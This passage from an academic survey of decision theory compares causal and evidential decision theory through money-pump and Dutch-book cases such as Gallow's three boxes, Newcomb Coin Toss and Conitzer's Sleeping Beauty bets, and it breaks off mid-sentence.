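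2. She isn't choosing yet, so she uses her ordinary conditional probabilities and expects the ticket to pay C − V if she does the act. If she does the act with probability P, the ticket is worth P × (C − V) to her. The bookie charges a little less than that.
3. While she is choosing, he offers to buy the ticket back for half the price. She now values her acts causally. If she does the act, she expects it to yield C, so the ticket is worth C − C, or nothing. If she does something else, it is worth nothing anyway. So selling it looks better whatever she does, and she loses half the price.

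Gallow's doors are a convenient example if the predictor can foresee even how the contestant breaks ties. When she is evenly undecided, each door has a CDT value of $50 and an EDT value of $20. If she opens the black door, the ticket pays her $50 minus whatever she finds there, so the door and ticket together give her exactly $50 whether or not the money is there.

Beforehand, she thinks there's an even chance that she'll open the black door and an 80% chance that it'll be empty if she does. The ticket is therefore worth ½ × (0.8 × $50 − 0.2 × $50) = $15 to her, and she buys it for $10. While she is choosing a door, the bookie offers her $5 for it. Leaving aside the $10 she has already spent, her options have these CDT values:

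| | Keep the ticket | Sell it for $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the black door | $50 | $55 |
| Open the white door | $50 | $55 |

She sells. Whichever door she opens, and wherever the money is, she has $5 less than if she had refused both trades.

This assumes she doesn't plan ahead. If she foresees that she'll sell the ticket for $5, she shouldn't pay $10 for it. The bookie can get around this with the trick from the Damascus case, by offering her $5 for a ticket even if she has none and would have to write him one herself. She'll accept while choosing a door, because she'll then think such a ticket is worth nothing. But beforehand, she values that deal at $5 − $15 = −$10. Buying his ticket first limits her loss to $5, so she does. Like the buyer on Monday, she pays to protect herself from a choice she expects to make under CDT.

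### Objections to Demski's argument

The argument works only if she has some chance of opening the black door. If she is certain that she won't, the ticket is worth nothing to her beforehand and the EDT value of opening the door isn't defined. The bookie also makes less when she is unlikely to open it. If the gap were still $30 but she had only a 1% chance of opening the black door, the ticket would be worth 30 cents and he could make at most about 15 cents.

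A causalist can therefore reply that a rational agent often knows what she'll do. In the problem with boxes L and M, a contestant who is sure of taking M values M at $20 under both theories. The theories still disagree about L, but she won't take L, so she'd pay nothing for a ticket on it. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to such a contestant, but thinks real agents are rarely so certain. The reply also helps little in the problem with the doors, where CDT itself leaves the agent undecided.

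Another commenter asked where the agent's uncertainty about what she'll do comes from. Suppose she has a small chance of slipping and doing something she didn't choose. A ticket on that act matters only if she slips. She'll sell it back as part of the act she does choose, when it's worthless anyway, but if she slips she may still have it, so the bookie can't be sure of a profit. Demski answers that CDT would still recommend the losing trades to such an agent, even if she doesn't end up making them, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to agents who are unsure what they'll do.

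The bets may also change what she does, a point Schwarz makes about Dutch books in general. You might be confident of something and still be right not to bet on it, because placing the bet would make it false. One bet can also affect whether another is worth taking. Demski suggests making the stakes too small to influence her choice, but admits that this isn't fully convincing and fails when two acts are tied. The doors in that example are tied, but she can sell the ticket for $5 whichever door she opens, so selling it gives her no reason to prefer one door over another.

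Finally, one could say that she reasonably changes her mind about the ticket as she makes her decision. Demski replies that she observes nothing new between the two trades. Even if she did, she knows in advance that she'll want to sell the ticket no matter what she learns, so she shouldn't have wanted it in the first place. The bookie has no hidden advantage either, since he needs only the act's probability and its two values, all of which she knows.

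Demski thinks the argument shows only that CDT and EDT should agree about the value of any act the agent might take, not that it favours EDT. But causalists can't easily accept even that. If a contestant might take either L or M, and CDT must agree with EDT about both, then L is worth $90 to her and M only $20, so she should take L.

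## Three boxes and a paid exchange

A causalist can respond to some of these losses by revising CDT. For example, she can hold that a rational agent chooses only ratifiable options, and so deny that the buyer may buy a box from the seller. Gallow's case Utility Cycle is harder to escape this way, because the exploiter relies only on a principle that many of the revised theories keep.

An agent may take one of three boxes, A, B or C. A predictor has forecast which one she'll take. He left that box empty, put $100 in the next one, and put a bill for $100 in the one after that, with A following C. If she takes the box with the bill, she has to pay it.

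| | Forecast A | Forecast B | Forecast C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Take C | −$100 | $100 | $0 |

Whichever box she takes, he predicts it correctly with probability 80%, and each of his two possible mistakes has probability 10%. He is just as accurate if she hesitates and then picks on a whim. The EDT value of every box is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 0, so an evidentialist is indifferent between them.

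Under CDT, the values depend on which way the agent is leaning. Let a, b and c be her probabilities, while she deliberates, that she'll take A, B and C. Her probability that he forecast A is 0.8a + 0.1(b + c), or 0.1 + 0.7a, and the other two forecasts work the same way. So:

CDT value of A = 70(c − b)

CDT value of B = 70(a − c)

CDT value of C = 70(b − a)

If she is sure she'll take A, then B is worth $70 to her and A is worth nothing. If she is sure she'll take B, she'd rather have C, and if she is sure she'll take C, she'd rather have A. No box is ratifiable, and the three have equal expected value only when she thinks she is equally likely to take each. So far, the case is an unstable decision like the one between the black and white doors.

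### Taking one box away

Now suppose someone removes C before she chooses. If the forecast was A or B, then B pays $100 more than A. If the forecast was C, B pays $200 less. She can no longer take C, but there is still a 10% chance that the predictor wrongly forecast that she would, and this chance is the same whether she takes A or B. So B is better by 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or $70. The formulas give the same result when c is zero:

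CDT value of A = 70a − 70

CDT value of B = 70a

Which way she is leaning makes no difference, so this choice is stable. The boxes are symmetrical, so she also prefers C to B by $70 if A is missing, and A to C by $70 if B is missing. Her preferences form a cycle, like those of the professor with three contracts.

To show how someone could profit from the circle, Gallow adds an assistant who fetches the box for the chooser. The forecast is now about which box the assistant ends up taking. She asks for A. The assistant says C is no longer available, but she can have B instead for $60. Keeping A is worth 70a − 70 dollars to her and exchanging it is worth 70a − 60, so she pays. He would have offered her C for $60 if she had asked for B, and A for $60 if she had asked for C.

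The box she ends up with is worth nothing on average, so her average loss is $60. In a single round she has an 80% chance of losing $60, a 10% chance of gaining $40 and a 10% chance of losing $160. If the predictor is perfect, she loses $60 every time. Whatever the boxes hold, she could have had the same box for free by asking for it at the start and turning down the exchange.

Unlike the professor facing the dean's simplest scheme, she gains nothing from knowing about the offer in advance, because the bad trade comes last whichever box she asks for.

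The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate. If he is right with probability r and equally likely to make either mistake, the exchange is worth 150r − 50 dollars to her before the fee. If he guessed at random, he would be right a third of the time and the exchange would be worth nothing. If he were right 40% of the time, she would pay up to $10 for it.

In a second version, Pay or A, she pays before she gets any box, as in Gustafsson's revised money pump. She can pay $60 or not, and her decision affects only the order in which she hears the offers. She knows the rules and works backwards:

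1. If she doesn't pay, she can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. In that choice she would take C. So she is really choosing between A and C, and takes A.
2. If she pays, she can take B or go on to a choice between A and C. In that choice she would take A. So she is really choosing between A and B, and takes B.
3. She is therefore choosing between A for free and B for $60. She prefers B by $70, so she pays.

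She could have had B for free by not paying, turning down A, and then choosing B over C.

### Who has to pay

The assistant exploits a principle that Gallow calls Minimal CDT. It applies only to choices between two options. If one option has the higher CDT value both when the agent is sure of taking it and when she is sure of taking the other, she must take it. In the choice between A and B, if she is sure of taking A, then A is worth $0 and B is worth $70. If she is sure of taking B, then A is worth −$70 and B is worth $0. B has the higher value in both cases, so she must take B. Minimal CDT does not settle unstable choices such as the black and white doors or Death in Damascus.

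Many people, including Gallow, reject ordinary CDT because of those unstable cases but still accept Minimal CDT. Gallow lists Ralph Wedgwood, David Barnett, Jack Spencer and Abelard Podgorski among them, along with Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, who want agents to deliberate until their beliefs settle. Requiring agents to choose ratifiable options doesn't save the $60 either, because paying for the exchange is ratifiable and refusing isn't.

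It would be hard for a causalist to give the principle up. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent has asked for A.

| | Forecast: she ends up with A | Forecast: she ends up with B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | −$100 |
| Pay $60 for B | $40 | −$60 |

Paying is better by $40 in each column, and she can't affect the forecast. This is Newcomb's problem with different amounts, and paying corresponds to taking both boxes. A causalist who told her to keep A would need a reason to treat this choice differently from the one in Newcomb's problem, and the only obvious reason is that she made another choice a moment earlier.

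It is less clear which box she should ask for in the first place, according to CDT. Schwarz thinks that, against a perfect predictor, nothing is stable at that stage, not even indecision. But his figures seem to contain a slip, because they are based on the contents of the box she asks for, when she will actually receive the next one. With that corrected, no single request is ratifiable, but being evenly undecided is an equilibrium in which each request is worth −$60. So a causalist can't dismiss the case on the grounds that CDT offers no guidance on her first request.

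She has a better way out if she is unpredictable. As Schwarz notes, if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision will end, all three forecasts are equally likely, even after she has asked for a box. On average, she then gains nothing from the exchange, so she refuses to pay for it. Gallow rules this out by stipulating that the forecasts are reliable however she comes to choose.

The causalist's usual answer to "why aren't you rich?" is also harder to give, because here everyone has the same three boxes, containing the same three amounts in some order. Someone indifferent between A and B would refuse the exchange and break even over many rounds. Gallow therefore concedes that a bad environment doesn't explain why the follower of CDT is poor.

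### Irrelevant alternatives

Gallow first defends Minimal CDT against a complaint that doesn't involve money. In an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, a diner chooses steak over chicken, hears that there is also fish, and says that in that case he'll have the chicken. He violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option can't make an impermissible choice permissible.

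A follower of Minimal CDT seems to do the same. She may not take A when only A and B are available, B when only B and C are, or C when only C and A are. So if she may take any box when all three are available, adding the third box has made an impermissible choice permissible. She could avoid this by saying that no choice is permissible with three boxes, but that gives little guidance to someone who has to take one.

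She has similar trouble with a principle about the order of offers. If an agent may pass over an option when choosing among three, she should also be allowed to pass it over when it is offered first and the other two afterwards, provided she stays rational, keeps the same desires and learns nothing unexpected. She can't be required to take both A and B when all three options are available, so the principle allows her to pass over at least one of them when it comes first. But in Pay or A, she must take A if A comes first and B if B comes first.

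Gallow answers that C isn't an irrelevant alternative, since some additions to a menu matter. Suppose your boss has you over for dinner and offers you soda or beer. You might take the soda so as not to look like a drunkard. If she also offers whiskey, you might take the beer instead. That switch isn't irrational, because her offer of whiskey is evidence about how she'll see you if you drink beer.

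In Utility Cycle, adding C doesn't change the payoffs of A and B or how reliable the forecasts are, so Gallow must justify counting C as relevant in some other way. With only A and B available, the agent's only reason favors B. Adding C also gives her a reason to prefer A, because A beats C and C beats B, but she has this reason only while C is available.

Gallow builds this into a condition called No New Cycles, which concerns when a choice from a short menu counts as part of a choice from a longer one, so that a verdict about the first carries over to the second. Adding the new options must not change how much the agent wants each old option in each state, or how good each old option is as evidence about the states. No old option may belong to a cycle of pairwise preferences that includes a new option. The choice between A and B fails this last test when C is added, so neither the independence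 principle nor the principle about the order of offers applies to it.

A simpler principle would require the agent to be equally likely to take each old option in both choices, but it would never apply if she gives every box on the longer menu some chance. Her probabilities for A and B can't both stay the same when C disappears. If the principle instead required the forecasts to be equally likely in both choices, she would leave one decision and enter another just by thinking, because her probabilities for the forecasts change while she deliberates. Gallow objects to this result on the grounds that an agent gets out of a decision by choosing.

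The new condition is rather convenient, since it stops the principle from applying exactly where Minimal CDT would have violated it, but some theories still violate the principle. Suppose there are three boxes, F, F\* and G. If the predictor forecast F or F\*, those two boxes hold $50 each and G is empty. If he forecast G, it holds $60 and the others are empty. He is 80% reliable. An agent who starts out equally likely to take each box thinks there is a 60% chance that he forecast F or F\*. So F is worth $30 to her and G is worth $24, and the gap grows as she leans towards F. If F\* is missing and she starts out evenly split between F and G, F is worth $25 and G $30, and she ends up with G. There is no cycle here, so No New Cycles doesn't justify her changing her mind when a duplicate of F is added. Ordinary CDT therefore violates the principle, but Gallow's rival theory, from *The Causal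 Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, never does if one accepts No New Cycles. Since that theory also includes Minimal CDT, Minimal CDT and the two principles are compatible.

Gallow readily admits that the agent still loses $60, but this does explain why she changes her mind. When she asked for A, one reason for choosing it was that it beat C, and the assistant removed that reason by withdrawing C. But he withdrew C only to make her pay, and she knew in advance that he would withdraw it.

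### Defending preferences that run in a circle

Other philosophers have defended circular preferences without having CDT in mind. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, describes two common replies to the dean. Frederic Schick suggested that the victim will notice the pattern after a trade or two and stop trading. Edward McClennen suggested that the victim can decide beforehand to refuse any trades that would end in his exploitation, and then stick to that decision.

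Schick's reply doesn't fit the paid exchange, because there is only one trade and she knew about it from the start. McClennen's reply would save her money, but to carry out her resolution she'd have to turn down an exchange that she thinks would leave her better off. If the predictor is perfect and she is sure she'll keep A, she believes that A is empty and that B holds $100. Refusing to pay $60 for B, as her resolution requires, amounts to one-boxing.

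Levy's own target is an argument by Gustafsson that leaves out the dean and has the professor choose one of the three contracts. Whichever he takes, he prefers another, so his preferences can't guide him to a choice he'd be content with. Levy replies that this assumes the professor's preferences between pairs of contracts determine his preferences when all three are available. They needn't, as an example from John Broome shows. Maurice prefers a trip to Rome to climbing in the Alps. He prefers climbing to staying at home, because staying at home would look cowardly if climbing were the alternative. But he'd rather stay at home than go to Rome. Offered all three, Maurice can happily go to Rome, because choosing Rome over the Alps looks cultured and he needn't regret not staying at home.

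This defence can prove too much. If we could always redescribe an option by what the agent turned down for it, nobody's preferences would be circular, and a rule against circular preferences would forbid nothing. Levy accepts that an agent must sometimes treat C chosen over A as equivalent to C chosen over B. But he argues that even then she may regard C differently when A and B are both available, and so be content with some choice among the three.

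The follower of CDT is better off than the professor in one respect, because at any given moment she values each box at an amount of money, so her preferences at that moment can't run in a circle. When she is evenly undecided among all three boxes, she values each at zero. The circle appears only when we compare her preferences across different menus, and those differ because removing a box changes how likely she thinks each forecast is. So her preferences seem no more incoherent than Maurice's. But Maurice could lose money too, if a travel agent who knew him offered his trips in the right order. *Money-Pump Arguments* argues against this sort of defence. Gustafsson allows an agent to treat two outcomes as different only when it's rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it isn't rational to care whether you could have had the same thing for free.

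### A tragedy of the commons

Gallow responds to the loss mainly by comparing the agent to the villagers and their common pasture. The agent can't commit her later self to a choice, so each of her choices can be rational even though together they lose her money. Gallow also points out that evidentialists lose money to causalists in some other sequences of choices, but finds the comparison more convincing.

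The idea comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. They discuss agents who face infinitely many choices and end in disaster if they follow standard decision theory and can't bind themselves. They argue that losses suffered only by agents who can't bind themselves don't count against the decision rule that led to them. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests that we reject it. Gallow accepts one unwelcome implication of this kind, which is that a causalist who excuses her own losses in this way can no longer use an evidentialist's losses over a sequence of choices as an argument against EDT.

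Schwarz agrees with Gallow that a sequence of choices can have a bad result without any of the choices being irrational. But he doesn't think the case of the boxes is a tragedy of the commons, because such tragedies require people with conflicting aims, and the agent with the boxes has the same aim in each choice. If every villager cared only about the total good of the village, none of them would graze a sheep that did more harm than good.

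Shared aims alone might not be enough to prevent a tragedy, since the two selves in Ahmed's Insurance share aims and still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. But in Utility Cycle the earlier self doesn't seem to disagree with the later one about the exchange. Suppose she could decide, before asking for a box, whether she'll exchange it. It seems she should decide not to, because she has no idea which box he forecast, so the boxes seem equally good, and the exchange costs $60.

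Schwarz shows that this is a mistake, at least if the predictor is perfect. If he forecast that she'd make the exchange, the box she'll ask for contains the bill and the next one is empty. If he forecast that she wouldn't, the box she'll ask for is empty and the next one contains $100. She can't change his forecast, and in both cases the exchange gets her $100 more for a $60 fee. She is relying on a correlation between the forecast and the box she'll ask for. CDT allows that, because she is now choosing only whether to exchange that box.

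This makes the comparison with the villagers look weaker. The villagers would all sign an agreement to limit their sheep. The agent would sign a promise to refuse the exchange if she could do so early enough to influence the forecast, but not after that, even if she hadn't yet asked for a box. At that later point, binding herself would help only if she could commit to her choice of box and her decision about the exchange together. She'd then be undecided between the three plans that involve no exchange, and would break even on average.

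### Whether the set-up is fair

Schwarz thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, and that the set-up favours evidentialists in a less obvious way. Suppose we watch many rounds with a perfect predictor and can see inside the boxes. When an evidentialist asks for A, the predictor has foreseen that she will keep it, so A is empty and B contains $100. When a follower of CDT asks for A, the predictor has foreseen that she will exchange it for B, so A contains the $100 and B is empty. In effect, the predictor checks what kind of person is coming and, if she follows CDT, puts the money in the box she is going to ask for.

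When the assistant makes his offer, the two women are already in different situations, which are separate columns in the table for the paid exchange. Only the follower of CDT chooses the better option in her column. She pays and ends up with −$60, but she would have lost $100 by keeping A. The evidentialist keeps A and ends up with nothing, when she could have made $40 by paying.

Schwarz grants that, strictly speaking, followers of CDT don't have worse options at the first stage. This is an important difference from Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer couldn't have got the million whatever she did. The woman who asked for A and got the bill could have asked for C and kept the $100, but she can fairly complain that the bill was in the box she was going to ask for.

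That complaint explains why she does worse than the evidentialist, but it doesn't explain why she paid $60 for B when she could have asked for it first and kept it. A causalist has to explain that with the reply to Newcomb Insurance, that an agent makes one choice at a time and never controls the whole plan. If she had asked for B first, she would have paid the assistant $60 to exchange it for C, which happened to contain $100.

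## Cases in which evidential decision theory pays

An evidentialist would refuse the assistant's exchange and both of the seller's boxes, and she would keep her dollar in Betting on the Past. If the causalist's losses in these cases discredit CDT, it matters whether the evidentialist can suffer similar losses. Several philosophers have tried to construct cases in which she does, and in many of them she pays to avoid learning something.

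### Keeping Oliver quiet

Gallow adapts a case from Wells, using the boxes L and M. The contestant is now playing for a poor orphan called Oliver, and cares only about how much money he gets. Oliver is allowed to look in the boxes. M always holds $10 more than L, so whatever he sees, he begs her to take M. But she follows EDT, which values L at $90 and M at $20. The producers then offer to let Oliver tell her what he sees. If she refuses, they'll take $60 from him.

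1. If she listens, she'll know what the boxes hold, so her choice will no longer be evidence about it. She'll take M whatever he says. For now, she values taking M at $20.
2. If she doesn't listen, she'll take L, which she values at $90. After the $60 charge, that leaves $30.

She therefore gives up $60 of Oliver's money to keep him quiet, and would give up anything less than $70. Whatever the boxes hold, he ends up with $70 less than if she had listened and taken M. This is a money pump, because she has paid for something she could have had for free by listening and then taking L anyway.

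Gallow objects that EDT recommends options that an agent knows her better-informed later self will wish she hadn't chosen. Arntzenius (2007) argues similarly in *No Regrets* that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and that EDT violates this principle while standard CDT doesn't. The box seller case makes it harder to claim that CDT satisfies the principle, because the customer can foresee that once she has paid for one box, she'll wish she had bought the other.

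Oliver still does better on average with an evidentialist, who gets him $30, than with a causalist, who listens, takes M and gets him $20. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent can look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. With a 90% reliable predictor, an evidentialist expects $900,000 if she doesn't look and $101,000 if she does, so she'll pay up to $799,000 not to look. Wells grants that she ends up richer than the causalist even after paying.

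Her payment conflicts with I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. She can reply that the theorem doesn't cover her case, because it requires acts and states to be independent (*Learning the Value of Value Learning*, 2025) and her act is evidence about the state.

### Boxes made of glass

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the agent sees what they hold before she chooses. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) explains that her choice gives her no evidence about the contents, because she already knows them. An evidentialist compares $0 with $1,000 if the box that may hold the million is empty, and $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 if it is full. Either way she takes both boxes, as a causalist does.

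Before she sees the boxes, however, an evidentialist would pay to bind herself to take only one. With a 90% reliable predictor, she would again pay up to $799,000. A causalist would pay for this commitment too, but only until the predictor makes his forecast. An evidentialist would still pay for it after the boxes are filled, when it can no longer affect what is in them.

When the contents of both boxes are visible, the people who do best take only one box, even when they can see the million. According to Schwarz, they include followers of functional decision theory, a rival to both CDT and EDT. Evidentialists and causalists agree that taking one box in this case is irrational, so evidentialists can't hold that it is always rational to choose as the richest people do. Ahmed answers in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that someone who sees the million belongs to a narrower group, the people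 who see it, and that two-boxers in that group get $1,000 more. This position is consistent, but a causalist will say that the contents of the boxes put the agent either in the group with the million or in the group without it, whether or not she can see them.

### A fair coin and a light

In the cases so far, the evidentialist has paid a fee and still come out ahead on average. In Wells's main case, Newcomb Coin Toss, she loses money on average. A fair coin decides whether a box holds $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent must take the box, but she can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying doesn't change what is in the box, so it seems that nobody should pay.

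A predictor has forecast whether she'll pay the $3,000, and has set a light accordingly. If the box holds the money and he forecast that she'd take it for free, he turned the light on. If it holds the bill and he forecast that she'd pay, he turned it off. In the other two cases, he tossed a coin to decide. She can look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, her choices have these EDT values, before any charge for not looking:

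| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box for free |
|---|---|---|
| She sees the light on | $3,000 | about $2,667 |
| She sees the light off | about −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| She doesn't look | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she pays, the predictor must have forecast it, in which case the light is on only if the box holds the money. So paying is a sure sign of a $3,000 profit. If she takes the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the bill. The reasoning is similar if the light is off. She therefore knows that if she looks, she'll pay $3,000 whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. Paying $2,000 not to look reduces her average loss to $1,000. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average.

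Better boxes don't explain why the causalist does better, since the coin filled them without regard to anyone's choice. Wells considers the excuse that the evidentialist loses only because she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free, and replies that the causalist can't bind herself either and still does better. This reply seems right, but it weakens the causalist's excuse in the opt-out case. An evidentialist who faces the box seller can't bind herself either, and she keeps her 20 cents.

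Ahmed replies in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells's example can be turned into four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's argument is that the comparison is unfair because the two women know different things at the first step, since one knows she'll follow EDT later and the other knows she'll follow CDT. Weatherson answers that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. He concludes that if this difference makes the comparison unfair in Wells's case, it also undermines the evidentialist's favourite argument against CDT.

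One can also criticise her without mentioning the causalist. She pays $2,000 and then takes a free box, when she could have looked at the light and taken the same box without paying anything.

Weatherson offers another case, in which the players have the same information when their choices diverge. A player sees how a fair coin lands and then says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the player's plan but hasn't seen the coin, hears what the player says and guesses how the coin landed. The table shows what the player gets.

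| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, player says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, player says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, player says Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, player says Down | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player says Up after heads. After tails, an evidentialist expects 34 from Up, because a demon who foresaw it would learn nothing about the coin and have to guess at random. She expects 44 from Down, because he would work out that the coin had landed tails. So she says Down. But then saying Up reveals to the demon that the coin landed heads, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages 42. A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT says Up after either result and averages 127.

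The evidentialist misses a gain here but doesn't lose any money, and Weatherson isn't recommending Gallow's theory. If the prize were a positive amount below 60 instead of 400, the evidentialist would do better on average. Yet the prize is irrelevant to the choice after tails, which is the only choice on which the two theories differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings to choose between theories.

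### The Yankees and the Red Sox

Arntzenius had earlier tried to show that causalists can get richer than evidentialists. In his example, the Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of baseball games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. An agent must bet on one team before each game.

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

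Suppose a bettor wins $1 or loses $2 if she bets on the Yankees, and wins $2 or loses $1 if she bets on the Red Sox. Without other information, she expects to gain 70 cents by betting on the Yankees and lose 70 cents by betting on the Red Sox. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. Whatever he says, the Red Sox bet then has the better payoff, so under EDT she always makes it and loses 70 cents a game on average. According to Arntzenius, a causal decision theorist would ignore the announcement, bet on the Yankees, and gain an average of 70 cents a game.

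Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections. They first argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. Telling a bettor in advance whether she'll win can make the prediction false. Suppose someone bets on the Yankees when told she'll win and on the Red Sox when told she'll lose. If the Red Sox are going to win the game, either announcement would be false.

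Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. In his book, Ahmed illustrates this with medical check-ups. People who go for check-ups are ill more often than people who don't, but that's no reason for someone who already feels faint to stay at home. She knows she belongs to a narrower group, in which people who go do better. Similarly, among bettors who know they'll win, those who choose the Red Sox make more, and among bettors who know they'll lose, those who choose the Red Sox lose less. Wells agrees that this defeats the argument. The agent expects the Red Sox bet to do worse only before the announcement, and EDT recommends it only afterwards.

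The evidentialist can foresee that she will have lost about $70 after 100 games, so she would pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor if she could. But Wells shows that a causalist who knows how she herself reasons would pay it too. Suppose the predictor tells her that she'll lose her bet. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she concludes that the Red Sox will win and wants to bet on them instead. But if she expects to bet on the Red Sox, the same reasoning makes her prefer the Yankees. The two bets look equally good to her when she thinks there is a one-third chance that she'll bet on the Yankees. Arntzenius's causalist can ignore the announcement only because Arntzenius assumes that she has no beliefs about which bet she'll make.

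### Buying better news

David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of commending "the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree, but they think neither Newcomb's problem nor paying not to look in the box proves him right. Someone who pays not to look at least prevents a later choice that she now thinks is bad. In Isaacs and Levinstein's own case, Torture, the agent pays and gets only better news.

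John's captors have tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a coloured light. After tails, the light is red with 90% probability and green otherwise, and after heads the probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

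If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he pays, he has to consider that he may be in the second round after a green light in the first. The chance of torture would be 50% after one green and one red light, but 90% after two red lights, because the second was rigged. His overall probability is therefore between the two, or about 87% if he gives equal weight to equally probable red flashes. Under EDT, he pays $1 for this reduction if he dreads torture enough.

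Paying has no effect on the coin. In a large group of prisoners who each see at least one red light, the captors would torture about 84% whether or not the prisoners paid, and those who paid would be poorer. The figure is below 90% because it counts each prisoner once, however many red lights he sees. Unlike one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, these payers have no winnings to point to.

Isaacs and Levinstein say that twins who are sure they choose alike could replace the memory loss. They admit that the argument fails on one disputed view of evidence, on which John learns from the red light only that he sees red at least once, so his probability of torture is the same whether he pays or not. They also accept that requiring ratifiable choices would probably stop him from paying, but doubt that a rational agent must meet that requirement.

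Evidentialists also pay in XOR Blackmail, where a reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if either her house has termites and she won't pay, or it has no termites and she will.

Conitzer (2015) goes further and constructs a Dutch book in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. Beauty wakes on Monday in a white or black room, depending on a coin. On Tuesday, with no memory of Monday, she wakes in either a grey room or one of the opposite colour to Monday's, depending on a second coin. Before the experiment, she pays 20 for a ticket worth 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's. If she buys every ticket, she loses 2 whichever way the coins land.

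In a white room, her probability for "opposite" is ⅔, so a ticket is worth only 22 to a causalist, who refuses it. An evidentialist reasons that if she buys it here, she also buys it in the black room. She would then gain 18 on the two tickets if the coin lands "opposite", and lose 24 on the one ticket if it lands "grey". Her expected gain is 4, so she buys. Conitzer's bookie doesn't need to know anything she doesn't, and two people who think alike and share a bank account can lose in the same way without any memory loss. An evidentialist could refuse to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about her choice in a black one, but that is hard to justify if the colour doesn't influence how she decides.

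### Which losses are alike

The costs in these cases differ in ways that matter for a comparison with CDT.

| Who pays, and in which case | Cost | Sure or expected | Could the agent have avoided it for free? | New information between choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, two boxes for sale | 25 cents | Expected | Yes | Only one choice |
| CDT, opt-out case | 20 cents | Sure | Yes | No |
| EDT, Oliver | $60 | Sure, but with a gain on average | Yes | Yes, if she listens |
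| EDT, transparent boxes | The price of the bond | Sure, but with a gain on average | Yes | Yes, when she sees the boxes |
| EDT, Newcomb Coin Toss | $2,000 | Sure fee, average loss of $1,000 | Yes | Yes, if she looks |
| EDT, Yankees and Red Sox | 70 cents a game | Expected | Only by betting on the Yankees | Yes, before each bet |
| EDT, Torture | $1 or $2 | Sure | Yes | No, only forgetting |
| EDT, XOR Blackmail | $1,000 | Sure, if the predictor is perfect | Yes | Only one choice |
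| EDT, Conitzer's Dutch book | 2 | Sure | Yes | Yes, the colour of the room |

Oesterheld and Conitzer use the last column to argue that CDT's inconsistency in the opt-out case is worse than EDT's with transparent boxes. Seeing the boxes explains why the agent changes her mind, as the forecast does in Newcomb's problem, but nothing comparable happens in the opt-out case. Once an evidentialist sees the boxes, she loses what Oesterheld and Conitzer call evidential control, meaning that her choice no longer tells her anything about the contents.

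A causalist can deny that the two events are equivalent, because she loses a real power to affect the boxes when the predictor makes his forecast, whereas an evidentialist who looks into them loses no power and only learns something true. The explanation is weakest in Newcomb Coin Toss, because the evidentialist knows beforehand that she'll pay $3,000 whether the light is on or off. Demski made a similar complaint about the causalist who buys a ticket knowing that she'll want to sell it. If that is a good objection to the causalist's trades, it seems to apply equally to an evidentialist who plans to take the box for free while knowing that any report about the light would make her want to pay for it.

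A loss of evidential control doesn't explain why John pays either. He isn't guarding against a later self who knows more, and the coin has already landed. XOR Blackmail is also a problem for Oesterheld and Conitzer's practical argument. They argue that anyone who can predict a follower of CDT has a financial reason to offer her the boxes, but someone who can predict evidentialists and find out whose houses have termites also has a financial reason to write them letters.

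## Revisions of causal decision theory, tested on the same cases

Evidentialists lose money too, so a causalist troubled by her own losses has some reason to try to repair CDT before abandoning it. Philosophers have proposed many repairs, mostly with Death in Damascus in mind. The sale of two boxes, the 20-cent fee for cancelling that sale and the $60 exchange of boxes are good tests of these repairs, because in each case the agent could have kept her money.

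Many of the revised theories look at what the options are worth to someone who is already sure which one she'll choose. For the sale, suppose the seller's mistakes are evenly split between the two wrong forecasts. The options then have these CDT values:

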